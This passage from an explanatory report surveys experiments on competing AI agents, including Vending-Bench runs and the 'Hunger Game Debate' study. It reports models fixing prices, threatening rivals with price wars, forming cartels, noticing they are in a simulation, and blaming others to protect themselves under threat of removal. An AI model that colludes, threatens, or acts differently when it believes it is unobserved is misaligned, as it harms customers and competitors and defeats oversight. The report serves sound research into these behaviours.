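Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and that Opus 4.7 negotiated supplier prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted. An agent that pays a swindler lowers its own score only by transferring money to someone else, so the payment is a mistake rather than a sacrifice.

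The comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from the missing training, because the two models differ in other ways. The gap is $2,184 at high effort and $7,945 at maximum effort. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 reasons so much at maximum effort that it has to compress its context more often and then loses information.

After Anthropic removed the training, Andon Labs saw no more lying or attempts to gain power over competitors, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. Anderson's claim that the bad behaviour disappeared is therefore not quite right. In one run the model considered whether fixing prices was collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. When it turned down a cartel, it seemed to do so more to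 avoid a penalty than on principle. It often identified its environment as a simulation, so it might behave differently with real customers.

Later models did not continue the improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 competed. Only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. Despite these schemes, it finished behind both of the others.

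In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and it proposed or arranged coordination more than twice as often per email. In one run, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

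In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in the round in which Sol broke its own price agreement. In the Arena, the version with competitors, Sol came first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182, but according to the Japanese site TechFeed, that figure comes from the version without competitors. The agents knew that their competitors were AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which ones, so they could not have favoured a copy of themselves even if one had been there.

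A deployer that sends agents to negotiate with strangers has a reason to want the training that Anthropic removed. Anthropic is working on training that would restore business skill without the dishonesty, and it may be possible to teach agents to resist lies without teaching them to lie. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made a series of decisions based on reports from four scouts, without being warned that one of them sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Mythos 5 was also the model that reached a truce in 98% of episodes, so being hard to deceive did not stop it from making peace.

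### Debating under threat of removal

Competition can also make agents worse at the job they share. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had groups of language models work on a question over several rounds, with each model proposing an answer after reading everyone's earlier proposals. In the competitive version, the researchers told each agent in its prompt that there could be only one winner and that the loser would "be removed from the platform". In some groups, another model also acted as a fair judge and commented on the quality of every proposal after each round.

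The table shows the results for groups of four agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. Factuality measures, from 0 to 1, how well the claims in an answer hold up when checked against web sources. The researchers measured what they call over-competition by having an AI judge rate the agents for boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on others and flattery.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with a fair judge |
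|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Hard factual questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Competition did the most damage on tasks with no single right answer. In the essay task, answers drifted off topic in 81% of debates with competition, compared with 15% without it. The judge reduced boasting and attacks on every task, but halved accuracy on factual questions. Ma and colleagues suspect that the judge made agents converge too early and discouraged the guessing that hard searches require. Groups of ten were somewhat less aggressive than groups of four under the same prompt.

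The prompt combined a contest with a threat of removal, so the experiment cannot show which of the two changed the agents' behaviour. The agents may also have competed partly out of obedience, since the prompt told them they were in a zero-sum game.

These agents had no teammates either, and an agent that improved another's answer would have hurt its own chances. As the debate went on, the agents more often blamed others to protect themselves when voting on the worst proposal. Afterwards, the researchers told each agent once that it had won and once that it had lost. When told it had won, Claude Opus 4 argued in 19% of cases that another agent deserved the victory more, while the other three never did. The debate was already over, so Opus 4 lost nothing by giving up the victory.

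### What a contest between teams would have to include

None of these experiments can show whether competition between deployers makes agents sacrifice more for their own side, because each agent acted alone. They show how agents work against rivals or cooperate with them. Hsing and colleagues, Tonini and Galke, and Zarov and colleagues did test rival teams, but the teams played for points in simple games, and no agent risked a task of its own.

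A better test would have two deployers compete for the same contract, each with a team of five agents. Each agent would have its own score and its own task, which it could solve. Agents could sometimes spend part of their budget on a tool that helps their teammates more than the spending hurts the agent. The experimenters would run the same teams with and without a rival and compare how much the agents give up. The rival team would use the same model in some runs and a different one in others, and the agents would know which.

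The contest model predicts that deployers would gain if their agents sacrificed more, but not that agents would do so unprompted. If agents behave like the Finnish students, they should contribute more as soon as a rival appears. If they see copies of themselves as part of their group, they should compete less hard against a rival team that runs on their own model. Letting the teams communicate would show whether they agree to do less work, which would suit both teams but leave the customer with a worse product.
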